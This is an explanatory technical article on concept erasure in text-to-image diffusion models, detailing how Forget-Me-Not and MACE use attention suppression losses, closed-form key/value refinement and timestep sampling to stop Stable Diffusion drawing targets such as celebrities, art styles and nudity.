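# Attention suppression losses for erasing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models

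## How a prompt controls the image in a diffusion model

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it stops drawing a particular target concept, such as a living person, a cartoon character, a painter's style, or nudity. The generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose weights are public. One group of erasure methods works on cross-attention, the part of the network that links words to places in the picture. These methods train the network with an attention suppression loss, which pushes the attention weights on the words naming the target concept towards zero.

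The demand for erasure starts with the training data. CompVis warns in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers versions 1.1 to 1.4, that the model was trained on a web-scale image collection containing adult material. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) add copyrighted artworks and deepfakes to the risks and find the alternatives to erasure inadequate. Anyone with the source code can switch off a filter on finished images. Retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 GPU-hours, and version 2.0 still produced explicit content after its developers had cleaned the training set.

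Editing the weights takes less computation. Lu and colleagues judge such edits by three criteria. Efficacy means that prompts containing the target's name no longer produce the target, generality means that the same holds for synonyms, and specificity means that unrelated concepts come out as before. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish concept erasure, which concerns what the model can draw regardless of which examples it learned from, from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples.

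### From noise to image

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In training, a computer takes a captioned image, adds a known amount of random noise, and adjusts the network until it can predict that noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, write the loss as

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

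Here ε is the noise, z_t is the noisy image at timestep t (a larger t means more noise), y is the caption, τ is the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and ε_θ is the denoising network. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts part of that prediction. This repeats, often for about 50 steps.

Denoising operates on a compressed version of the image, produced by a separate autoencoder, rather than on pixels. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. The denoising network is a U-Net, a stack of layers that shrinks this grid to coarser resolutions and then enlarges it again. After the last denoising step, the autoencoder turns the clean grid back into pixels.

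At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The program then combines them, a technique that *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes under its usual name, classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_empty + ω(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect on the image when the guidance scale ω is above one. The CompVis sample code sets ω to 7.5. The developers trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to handle an empty prompt by dropping the caption from 10 per cent of the training examples. The network can therefore generate images without a prompt, which is one reason to distinguish its ability to generate images from its response to a prompt.

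### From words to vectors

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index in a fixed dictionary. Each index has its own learned vector, called the token's input embedding. The encoder computes one output embedding per position from these vectors, and the denoising network receives only the output embeddings.

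The sequence always has 77 positions. In an example from *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" takes up seven of them: a start token, the five words and an end-of-text token. Padding tokens fill the other 70. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, these are repeats of the end-of-text token, as *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) points out. Version 2.1 pads differently. Most prompts therefore have far more padding tokens than words.

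Inside the encoder, attention layers mix information between positions, so a token's output embedding reflects other tokens as well as itself. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) attributes the one-way direction of this mixing to a causal mask, which limits each position to itself and the positions before it. In the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk in a garden", where Elon Musk is the target concept, the tokens of the name are the target tokens and the remaining words are the co-existing words. The embedding of "garden" can carry information about Musk, but the embedding of "photo" cannot, because "photo" comes before the name.

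In the text encoder, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Nothing precedes the start token, so its embedding is the same for every prompt. Yu and colleagues found that it has no meaning of its own, but that the model fails to generate images properly without it. The padding tokens come after the prompt, and no mask stops them from attending to it, so each can hold some information about the target concept. How much they hold in practice has to be tested by experiment.

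In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, the output at the end-of-text token represents the whole caption, and training compares only that output with the image. Stable Diffusion, however, feeds all 77 outputs to the U-Net. Kim and No stress that the U-Net therefore depends on 76 embeddings that CLIP's training never directly optimised.

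### Cross-attention and self-attention

Text reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers and by no other way. Each such layer computes three matrices. The queries Q come from the image, one vector for each position in the grid. The keys K and the values V come from the text, one of each per token, and the layer obtains them by multiplying the output embeddings by two learned matrices, W_K and W_V. The layer then calculates

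A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

and passes on the product AV. The number d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. For image position i and token j, the entry in A is

A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

where the sum runs over all 77 tokens. A query that points in nearly the same direction as a token's key gives that token a large weight. Researchers say that the position "attends to" the token; the phrase means no more than this weight.

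The weights at each image position sum to one, so the layer's output there is a weighted average of the 77 value vectors. Suppose a position inside a bicycle wheel has a weight of 0.5 on "bicycle", 0.3 on the start token and 0.2 spread over the other 75 tokens. The value vector of "bicycle" then makes up half of the layer's output at that position. If training lowers the weight on "bicycle", the weights on the other tokens must rise by the same total.

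Each column of A holds one token's weight at every image position. These weights form a picture when arranged on the image grid, called the token's cross-attention map. A layer has several attention heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with their own matrices. Each token has a separate map for every head, layer and denoising step.

*A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the attention map links a token to a region, and the value holds the content that arrives there. A change to W_K can empty a token's map without changing its value vector. Keys and values are both computed from embeddings in which the text encoder has already mixed information between tokens. Lu and colleagues note that the keys and values of co-existing words therefore carry information from the target tokens.

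Self-attention uses the same formula, but its queries, keys and values all come from the image, so each position attends to other positions instead of to the text. On the 64 by 64 grid, a cross-attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 77 columns, while a self-attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Self-attention layers help make distant parts of a picture consistent, such as the two wheels of a bicycle. They also extend a word's influence beyond its own cross-attention map, because information that cross-attention adds at one position can spread to others in the next self-attention layer.

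### Attention maps as a guide to where words act

The idea that a word's attention map shows where the word acts in the image goes back to two papers from 2022. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) noticed that in Google's Imagen model, the pixels of a bear attend most to the word "bear". When they generated an image of a lemon cake and reused its maps with prompts for other cakes, the new images kept the original layout. Without those maps, the same random seed gave an unrelated composition. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt but kept the bicycle's maps through every step, the model still drew a bicycle.

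In the edit that comes closest to erasure, Hertz and colleagues multiplied the attention map of a single word by a factor between −2 and 2. Scaling the map for "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" made the ball more or less fluffy. This is causal evidence, although it consists of example pictures rather than measured rates. The edit also left the other maps unchanged, whereas in a retrained network the softmax shifts the lost weight onto other tokens.

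In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how well the maps match the finished picture. They made one heat map per word by enlarging all the word's maps to the size of the image and adding them up over heads, layers and steps. They then generated 100 images from ordinary captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0, outlined the objects by hand, and divided the area shared by the outline and the heat map by the total area the two cover. At the best threshold, the average was 64.8 per cent for common object categories, compared with 20.4 per cent for a mask over the whole image and 84.0 per cent for the best segmentation program trained on such categories. For a second set of captions, with the nouns swapped at random, the average was 60.8 per cent.

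The maps locate objects well, if roughly, but they are less reliable for showing how far a word's influence extends. Tang and colleagues found that descriptive adjectives attend far beyond the nouns they modify, and that changing only the adjective altered the entire scene even with the layout held fixed. Summing the maps across all heads also hides differences between the heads. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes a way to rank heads by how strongly they respond to a given visual concept. Despite these limitations, *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists cross-attention as a common tool for both editing and interpretation.

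If a concept appears in the image where the attention maps for its name are strong, then training the network to weaken those maps should keep the concept out of the image.

### Removal or a lost name

Work on attention suppression repeatedly uses *LoRA* (2021), a technique first developed for language models, to edit the network. LoRA freezes the trained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-four update has 8,000 numbers to learn instead of a million. Lu and colleagues train a separate LoRA module for each concept they erase.

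Textual inversion (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022, *An Image is Worth One Word*) teaches a model a new word without changing the model's weights. It starts from three to five images of, for example, a particular teapot, and searches for one input embedding that makes the model reproduce them. Gal and colleagues wanted to let users put their own belongings into generated scenes, but the same search can be used to look for a concept that someone has tried to erase.

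That possibility weakens the most obvious remedy, which is to delete the concept's name from the tokenizer's dictionary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reject this remedy in *Forget-Me-Not* because inversion can recover the concept, so the model has not really forgotten it. Yet they define forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", and a network could meet that definition while keeping everything it needs to draw the target. *MACE* sets the stricter goal of a model "incapable of generating images depicting the concepts".

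Under the first definition, the network loses its prompt grounding for the target, the link by which a word in the prompt controls what appears in the image. Under the second, removal, the network can no longer draw the target by any route. An ordinary test with the target's name cannot distinguish the two, since the target is missing from the image in both cases. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the usual evaluations in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, and Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* whether an edited model has lost its knowledge of a concept or merely avoids it. Distinguishing the two requires a recovery test, which tries to produce the concept using something other than its name.

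An attention suppression loss acts on the attention maps of the target tokens, which link the word to the picture. The form of the loss does not show whether training also destroys the model's ability to draw the concept or only disconnects that ability from the word.

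## Forget-Me-Not: training a model to ignore a name

Hertz and colleagues weakened a word's effect by scaling its attention map during image generation. Forget-Me-Not aims to make that change permanent by training the network until the map stays weak without scaling. In a University of Oregon report on the method, Zhang and colleagues start from the premises that a text-to-image model remembers a concept by cross-attending to the prompt, and that the attention scores between image positions and words correlate strongly with whether the concept appears in the image. They hypothesise that a network trained to lower those scores will become "less sensitive to the target concept and ultimately forget it".

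Lowering attention scores makes the network less sensitive to the target tokens almost by definition, but it doesn't necessarily make the network forget the concept. That would follow only if remembering a concept consisted entirely of attending to the prompt. Stable Diffusion can generate images from an empty prompt, which is a reason to doubt this.

### One training step

To erase Elon Musk, the user supplies a prompt such as "a photo of Elon Musk", the positions of the target tokens in it, and a few reference images of Musk. These can be photographs or images that the model generated. The program then repeats five steps:

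1. Pick a reference image x_0, a random timestep t and some random noise ε.
2. Mix the image with the noise: x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε, where ᾱ_t is a fixed number for each timestep that sets how much of the image survives.
3. Run the U-Net once on x_t and the prompt, and keep the attention matrices from all 16 cross-attention layers.
4. Take the columns of the target tokens from every matrix, square the entries and add them up.
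5. Adjust the trainable weights by one gradient step that lowers this sum.

Written out, the sum in step 4 is

L = Σ_m Σ_{j∈N} Σ_i (A_ij^(m))²

where m runs over the matrices from step 3, N is the set of target tokens, and i runs over the image positions. Zhang and colleagues call it the attention re-steering loss.

The Oregon report illustrates the loss with a toy matrix that has nine rows, one for each pixel of a three-by-three image, and eight columns, one for each token of the prompt. Three of the columns belong to the target concept, so the loss covers 27 of the 72 numbers. If the middle pixel gives the three target tokens weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it contributes 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30, to the loss. If training lowers all three weights to 0.05, it contributes only 0.0075. The combined weight of the other five tokens then rises from 0.2 to 0.85, and the formula doesn't determine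 how that weight is divided among them.

Ordinary diffusion training compares the network's predicted noise with ε. Here the network still predicts the noise in step 3, but the program discards the prediction. Zhang and colleagues stress that the attention scores are the only training objective. The reference images therefore don't show the network what to draw instead of Musk. They only put the U-Net into the state it would be in halfway through generating a picture of him, so that the loss uses the attention maps that matter for drawing him.

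The loss also has no term for preserving other concepts, so the program never compares the edited network with the original on "Bill Gates" or "a dog". Only the training setup protects other concepts. The text encoder stays frozen, and the user can limit training to the cross-attention layers (a choice Zhang and colleagues examine in an ablation) and stop it before much else has changed.

The last line of the algorithm in the 2023 paper is "until Concept forgotten", with no numerical threshold, so whoever inspects the images must judge when to stop training. In the notes to their public code, Zhang and colleagues advise users to tune the number of steps and the learning rate because the best values vary by concept.

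The same notes describe a setting that adds the loss to the end-of-text token, which also carries the name. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, covering only one end-of-text token would miss the padding tokens, which Kim and No describe as near-identical copies of it. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated their method on version 2.1, which pads differently, so a result on one version may not hold for the other.

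### Cost

The method's main attraction is speed. Zhang and colleagues report that erasing an easy concept, such as Elon Musk, can take as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds, but in one of their ablations the runs on Van Gogh's style go up to 550 steps. The edit can also be a small add-on to the model, which users can share like a software patch.

Independent tests support the claim that Forget-Me-Not is fast. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark of nine erasure methods, found that it took about one-eighteenth as long as Erased Stable Diffusion, which trains the network to steer its noise predictions away from the target concept, and used about the same amount of memory. It was also somewhat faster than Unified Concept Editing, which computes new attention weights from a formula instead of training them. Forget-Me-Not is still used as a baseline, but it is weak at erasing objects. *Look But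 Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists its unlearning accuracy on objects as 45.64 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best methods.

### Targets without a name

Some targets, such as a style the user knows only from a picture, have no usable name. For these, Zhang and colleagues add an optional first stage called concept inversion. They run textual inversion on the reference images, put the learned tokens into the prompt where the name would stand, and apply the attention loss to those tokens. The three target columns in the toy matrix correspond to learned tokens of this kind. The inversion adds computation before the attention training.

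Forget-Me-Not also uses this stage for targets that have a name. If learned tokens replace "Elon Musk" in the training prompt, the loss acts on the attention maps of those tokens, not those of the actual words. A later prompt with the real name gives a different picture only because the model uses the same query and key matrices for every token, so weakening the response to the learned tokens also weakens the response to words with similar embeddings.

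Inversion had mixed results. With it, the edited model kept more of the original poses and details in its portraits. For "airplane", the learned tokens failed, although the plain word had worked. Zhang and colleagues suspect that suppressing those tokens quickly damages the model's ability to generate anything. They also say the learned tokens depend on choices that have little to do with the concept, namely the prompt templates, the number of tokens and the words from which the search starts.

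### ConceptBench and the example pictures

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues assembled ConceptBench, a set of concepts from LAION, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. In the 2023 paper it has three categories: identities (people, franchises, animal breeds and brands), objects, and styles. In the Oregon report it has six categories, including one for relations, with six concepts each. Some concepts fall within others, such as "husky" within "dog", so a tester can check whether erasing one damages the other. Neither the paper nor the report gives the share of images in which a target still appeared after training, and most of the evidence consists of example pictures.

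In one example, Zhang and colleagues erased Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from the same model. Prompts with either name then produced pictures of other people, a man for Musk and a woman for Swift. Bill Gates and Emma Watson remained recognisable, though the pictures of Gates and of "a man" changed slightly in pose and style. Zhang and colleagues infer that the method affects closely related concepts more than distant ones. After they erased Picasso's and Van Gogh's styles, prompts for those styles produced pictures in a new painting style that belonged to neither.

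For nudity, Forget-Me-Not generated eight images with the prompt "a photo of naked", trained on them, and then tried the same prompt again. Of the four results it prints, one changed from a naked man to a group of smiling women, one lost its human figure, and two showed clothed people. Because the training images and the test used the same prompt, the example is evidence that the method works for that prompt, but not for other ways of asking for nudity.

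The most informative pictures come from what Zhang and colleagues call concept correction, which erases a prompt's dominant meaning so that others can appear. "James Bond" almost always gave Daniel Craig, but after they erased Craig, other actors appeared in the role. Erasing the actress Liu Yifei had the same effect on a film poster of Mulan. The prompt "a photo of a mango" gave pictures of dogs, presumably because people name their pets Mango and post photographs of them. Excluding "dog" with a negative prompt, which tells the model what to leave out, gave cats instead, but attention training restored the fruit.

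In these cases, the reference images must determine what is erased. The Oregon report describes an experiment on the word "apple", which can mean the fruit or the company. Zhang and colleagues trained on generated pictures of the fruit, and the edited model then drew a fruit resembling an orange in one picture and the company's logo in another. The token is the same in both senses, so only the noisy pictures of fruit, through the queries they produce, could have made the training erase one sense and not the other. The attention loss can thus be more selective than a ban on a word.

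Concept correction also shows that "forgetting" need not mean losing the ability to draw something. Someone who wants a picture of a mango doesn't want the model to lose its ability to draw dogs. Zhang and colleagues explain the result as "forgetting the connection" between the prompt and the images of dogs and cats, a loss of prompt grounding that fits their definition of forgetting. Yet they use the same training procedure to erase a person, and their first goal for any such method is to remove the target concept from the model. Under the definition in the Oregon report, a generator has forgotten a concept if its images for a prompt no longer contain what one would have expected, while other concepts keep their quality. A model that could still draw Musk in some other way would also satisfy this definition.

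### The Memorization Score

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure forgetting inside the model, using what they call the Memorization Score. For Elon Musk, they pass the prompt "Elon Musk" through the text encoder and keep the output at the end-of-text token as the reference. They then run textual inversion on a fixed set of pictures of Musk, once with the original model and once with the edited one, and pass the learned tokens from each through the same text encoder. Each model's score is the cosine similarity between its result and the reference, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. They average the score over five runs because inversion is partly random, and count forgetting as successful if the edited model scores lower than the original.

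The text encoder has to stay the same for this comparison to work, which is one reason why the method trains only the U-Net. The 2023 paper and the Oregon report give different scores:

| Target concept | Before and after, 2023 paper | Before and after, Oregon report |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 0.943 → 0.848 | 0.863 → 0.585 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 → 0.836 | 0.925 → 0.898 |
| Apple | 0.696 → 0.493 | 0.642 → 0.345 |
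| Van Gogh | 0.916 → 0.684 | – |
| Google | 0.940 → 0.811 | – |
| Zebra | 0.972 → 0.899 | – |
| Horse | 0.877 → 0.808 | – |
| Picasso | – | 0.956 → 0.589 |
| Dog | – | 0.842 → 0.676 |

All the scores fall, but several do not fall far. For Musk in the 2023 paper, the angle between the learned embedding and the name grows from about 19 degrees to 32. Whether that is a lot depends on how similar the text embeddings of unrelated concepts are, and their similarity can be surprisingly high. Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024), in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, used a CLIP model to compare simple class labels such as "cat" and "airplane" with a dictionary of mostly unrelated ones, and found an average similarity of around 0.75. By that standard, the embedding for Musk in the edited model is still closer to his name than an unrelated label would be, while the one for Van Gogh is not.

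The comparison is rough because Goodge and colleagues used a different encoder from the one in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and all their labels began with the same words. The value of 0.345 for Apple suggests that similarities in Zhang and colleagues' set-up can go much lower. The score has no zero point, such as its value for a person the model has never seen, so we cannot tell what fraction of the distance to complete forgetting a fall of 0.095 represents.

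The measurement is also unstable. Before any erasure, Musk scores 0.943 in one version and 0.863 in the other, a gap almost as large as the effect of erasing him in the 2023 paper. Mickey Mouse's score falls further than Musk's in the 2023 paper, but much less than Musk's in the Oregon report. Textual inversion probably causes some of this variation. According to *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), embeddings learned by textual inversion tend to drift away from related words, even in unedited models. An embedding learned for a cat, for example, moves away from "cat" and "kitten". Erasing one concept and measuring the score of another would control for this drift, but the published tables include only the erased concepts.

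We could not tell from even a precise score whether the edit removed Musk from the model or only broke the link between him and his name, because the score would be expected to fall in both cases. If the edited model could no longer draw him at all, textual inversion would still return the least bad embedding it could find, which might lie anywhere. The score would also fall if the model could still draw him perfectly well from a new embedding far from his name, since textual inversion would find that embedding.

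Telling the two apart requires looking at the pictures that the learned embedding produces. When Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion, they generated 64 images from each learned embedding and measured how closely these resembled the originals. The Memorization Score uses their search but omits this check. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) did look at the pictures in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, and found that learned embeddings brought back many, but not all, of the objects that Forget-Me-Not had erased.

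### The 2024 workshop version

In a revised paper, published at a computer vision workshop in 2024, Zhang and colleagues define forgetting more modestly, as weakening the correlation between a concept and its expected appearance. They present this as an advantage over methods that replace the target with something the user chooses, because the model can fall back on whatever it would naturally draw next.

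To show what the model falls back on, Zhang and colleagues set the attention scores of "Elon Musk" to zero while the original model, without any further training, generated an image. The model produced a picture of a different man. This supports their premises better than a correlation would, since they changed the attention and the identity changed with it. But the picture still showed a middle-aged man, and they conclude that some of the name's meaning survives in other tokens. Because of the causal mask, these can only be tokens that come after the name, which in "a photo of Elon Musk" are the end-of-text token and the padding tokens.

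The experiment also gave them training data for a second objective, the visual denoising loss. The program generates a picture x_0 of the target and a counterpart x̃_0 with the target's attention set to zero. It adds noise to x_0, lets the network predict that noise, and uses the prediction to estimate the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

The loss is the mean squared difference between x̂_0 and x̃_0. The network learns to turn a noisy picture of Musk into the anonymous man. Unlike the attention loss, this loss specifies what the model should draw, and it uses the noise prediction that the original algorithm discarded. Zhang and colleagues found that the two losses work separately or together. The attention loss is more convenient because it needs no paired images, while the visual loss tends to concentrate the training on the main concept because the images in each pair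 share minor details.

Because of this addition, a result for Forget-Me-Not may concern the method with or without the visual loss. The workshop paper repeats the seven Memorization Scores from 2023 exactly, so those presumably come from the attention loss alone. Zhang and colleagues last updated the public code on 17 July 2023, according to an index of software repositories that checked it in March 2025. Tests that use this code therefore probably cover the attention loss without the visual one.

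ConceptBench no longer appears by name. Comparisons with two rival methods replace it, along with a second measure, the CLIP score, which rates how well generated images match their prompt. In one comparison, on erasing the French horn, Erased Stable Diffusion also spoiled pictures of violins, and Ablating Concepts, set to replace the horn with "instrument", blended the horn with a violin. Forget-Me-Not removed the horn's features and left the violin intact. This is a single example, chosen by Forget-Me-Not's developers.

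The CLIP scores are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues want them to fall, but only a little, because a model that has forgotten corgis should still draw a dog. The score fell from 0.274 to 0.233 for Van Gogh, but only from 0.312 to 0.310 for the zebra, a change so small that the images may still have contained zebras. Yet the zebra's Memorization Score fell by 0.073, about as much as the horse's, so at least for this concept, a lower Memorization Score is poor evidence that the animal was gone from the images.

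The stated limitations are the same in all three versions. The method has trouble with abstract concepts, and success may require tuning the settings by hand for each target. In the notes to the code, Zhang and colleagues suggest that users who want to erase a person isolate the face and use only the attention scores from its pixels, instead of adding up the attention from every position in the image.

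## MACE: suppressing attention only where the concept appears

In their notes to the Forget-Me-Not code, Zhang and colleagues suggest isolating the face as an optional step. MACE, short for "mass concept erasure", makes a mask of this kind part of the loss. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that its code is partly based on Forget-Me-Not's. The user supplies a trained model and a list of target phrases and gets back a single edited model. The method doesn't need the original training data or a list of synonyms.

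Lu and colleagues argue that earlier methods mostly ignored the traces of the target in co-existing words, and damaged unrelated concepts by training at the noisiest timesteps. Those methods also coped badly with long lists of targets. If they erased concepts one after another, later training overwrote earlier training, and if they erased them together, the edits interfered. MACE responds with three stages:

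1. Closed-form refinement recomputes the key and value matrices so that co-existing words stop carrying the target concept.
2. LoRA training applies a masked attention suppression loss to the target tokens, with a separate module for each target.
3. Fusion combines all the modules into one set of key and value matrices.

### Which stage suppresses attention

MACE applies its suppression loss in the LoRA stage, to the attention maps of the target tokens. Although the first stage is called "closed-form cross-attention refinement", it uses no attention maps or images. It solves an equation about text embeddings to change the keys and values of the co-existing words.

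The refinement makes vectors more alike, and those vectors belong to the words around the target, but two later papers describe it incorrectly. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) gives a formula that contains the target's own embeddings, as if the new matrices were meant to treat "airplane" as "sky". *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes the refinement as minimising the similarity between target concepts and generic or unrelated ones.

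This may be partly due to confusion with an earlier method. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2024) also uses a closed-form solution to edit the matrices that carry text into the image network. According to *EMMA*, the user of that method picks a replacement for the model to draw instead of the target.

When MACE blocks a concept, the remapped words, the suppressed name or both may be responsible. Only an ablation can separate the effect of attention suppression from that of the remapping.

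### The closed-form refinement

Lu and colleagues illustrate the refinement with "airplane" as the target and "sky" as its stand-in. In the prompt "a photo of the airplane over the hills", the embedding and key of "hills" carry some information about the airplane. Encoding the prompt with "sky" in place of "airplane" gives "hills" a slightly different embedding, without that information. They look for a new key matrix W'_k that maps the first embedding to the key that the original matrix W_k gave for the second.

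The objective to minimise is

Σ_i ‖W'_k e_i^f − W_k e_i^g‖² + λ₁ Σ_j ‖W'_k e_j^p − W_k e_j^p‖²

Here e_i^f is the embedding of a co-existing word beside the target, e_i^g is the embedding of the same word beside the stand-in, and e_j^p is an embedding whose key should not change. The first sum is small if "hills" beside "airplane" gets nearly the same key as "hills" beside "sky". The second is small if the new matrix gives the preserved embeddings nearly the same keys as the old one did. λ₁ sets the balance between the two sums. The same calculation, with W_v in place of W_k, gives a new value matrix.

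The objective is quadratic in the entries of W'_k, so a computer can find the best matrix without gradient steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W'_k = (Σ_i W_k e_i^g (e_i^f)ᵀ + λ₁ Σ_j W_k e_j^p (e_j^p)ᵀ) C⁻¹

where C = Σ_i e_i^f (e_i^f)ᵀ + λ₁ Σ_j e_j^p (e_j^p)ᵀ.

The solution exists if C has an inverse, which it does unless some direction in the embedding space is at right angles to every embedding in both sums. Lu and colleagues consider such a direction very unlikely, because by default the preserved embeddings come from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. The sums over these embeddings don't depend on the target, so the program can compute them once and store them.

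Subtracting W_k from both sides shows which words drive the edit:

W'_k − W_k = W_k Σ_i (e_i^g − e_i^f)(e_i^f)ᵀ C⁻¹

A word contributes only if its embedding changes when "sky" replaces "airplane". The text encoder's causal mask gives "photo" the same embedding in both prompts, so it contributes nothing. The whole edit comes from the words after the target, "over the hills". Padding tokens can also carry traces of the name, although Lu and colleagues describe the refinement only for words.

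The objective contains no term that remaps the target tokens. Lu and colleagues intend the keys of these tokens to stay unchanged because a target often shares words with concepts that the user wants to keep. If the refinement mapped "Bill" in "Bill Clinton" to "person", it would affect Bill Murray too. The formula only approximately preserves these keys, because W'_k applies to every token and can shift the key of "airplane" if its embedding resembles those of the co-existing words.

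This stage leaves the name almost intact, so it can't erase much by itself. In an ablation on 100 celebrities, the refined model still generated recognisable images of most of them.

### Choosing a stand-in and what to preserve

The stand-in is normally a broader category that includes the target. In the experiments, it was "a person" for groups of celebrities, "art" for painters' styles and "a person wearing clothes" for nudity. For ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Lu and colleagues found no suitable broader category and picked generic scenes at random. The stand-in was "ground" for airplanes and "sky" for automobiles, dogs and trucks.

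The user can also name concepts to protect. When erasing celebrities, Lu and colleagues added 100 other celebrities to the preserved embeddings, with a separate weight λ₃. They raised this weight from 0.8 when erasing one person to 20 when erasing 100. They did the same for artists whose styles they wanted to preserve.

The MS-COCO captions mention cats, dogs and airplanes, so preserving the keys from those captions would have protected objects that the edit was supposed to erase. When erasing objects, MACE therefore replaces the second sum with ‖W'_k − W_k‖², which penalises any change to the matrix, whichever words it affects. The best balance evidently depends on the object, since the published settings for λ₁ range from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, cats and ships.

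### The masked attention loss

The second stage turns to the name itself. For each target, the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates eight images, and Grounded-SAM, a program that finds an object from a written description and outlines it, marks the target in each one. Training then proceeds much as in Forget-Me-Not, but it starts from the refined network, and the loss is

L = Σ_{i∈S} Σ_l ‖A_{t,l}^i ⊙ M‖_F²

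S is the set of target tokens, and A_{t,l}^i is the cross-attention map of token i in layer l at timestep t. The mask M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, and ‖·‖_F² is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries. If M were 1 everywhere, the loss would be the same as Forget-Me-Not's.

Suppose a target token has an attention weight of 0.6 at the middle position of a three-by-three image and 0.1 at each of the other eight. Without a mask, it contributes 0.6² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.44 to the loss. With a mask that includes only the middle position, it contributes 0.36, and the loss does not penalize the other eight weights.

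Lu and colleagues reason that a concept can appear in an image only if it strongly influences several patches, so its tokens must have high attention weights in those patches. The loss reduces those weights and excludes the background. In the notes to their code, Lu and colleagues warn that results may suffer if the masks are rough or missing. The mask should matter less for a painter's style, which usually covers the entire picture.

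The mask is used only during training, not when the edited model generates an image. A token has the same key at every image position, so lowering its attention in one part of the picture also affects similar queries elsewhere. The mask selects the queries that arise where the network is drawing the target, and training moves the key away from them.

### What the LoRA module changes

Only the key and value matrices change in this stage. With B and D as LoRA's two thin matrices, the new key matrix is

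Ŵ_k = W'_k + BD

Lu and colleagues use rank one, the smallest possible, so B is a single column b and D a single row d. For a token with embedding e, the key then changes by b(d·e). All keys move along the same line, and d·e determines how far each one moves. Ideally, training finds a d that makes d·e large for the target tokens and almost zero for other words, and a b that points away from the queries inside the mask. In a layer that works on the 64 by 64 grid, W_k has 245,760 entries, while b and d together have 1,088.

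The loss affects the value matrices only indirectly, because it contains attention weights but no values. The values in one layer change the image features that later layers use to compute their queries, which changes the attention maps in those layers. Lu and colleagues nevertheless found that training the key and value matrices together worked better than training either alone.

Each module gets 50 training steps, or 120 for explicit content. As in Forget-Me-Not, the attention loss is the only training objective.

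### Timesteps 200 to 400

Forget-Me-Not draws the timestep t uniformly from the whole range, which in Stable Diffusion runs from 1 to 1,000. MACE draws it from the density

ξ(t) = (1/Z) [σ(γ(t − t₁)) − σ(γ(t − t₂))]

with t₁ = 200, t₂ = 400 and γ = 0.05. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Z makes the total probability equal to one. The first sigmoid switches the density on around t₁, and the second switches it off around t₂. A larger γ would make both edges steeper. With these settings, about 86 per cent of the draws fall between 200 and 400, and fewer than one in a thousand are above 500, compared with half under a uniform distribution.

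Generation runs from high timesteps to low ones, so in a 50-step run, timesteps 400 to 200 correspond roughly to steps 30 to 40. Lu and colleagues argue that the content of the image is usually settled by then. A portrait of the actor Paul Walker starts as a vague face that could belong to anyone, including another actor, Paul Wesley. The image becomes a particular person only after a turning point, which physicists studying diffusion models call spontaneous symmetry breaking. An edit that changes the predictions before this point can therefore damage portraits of other people named Paul.

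The 100 celebrities in the main test include many such pairs. Lu and colleagues erased Bill Clinton but wanted to keep Bill Murray, and erased Emma Stone but wanted to keep Emma Roberts. In their example pictures, Murray remains recognisable after the edit.

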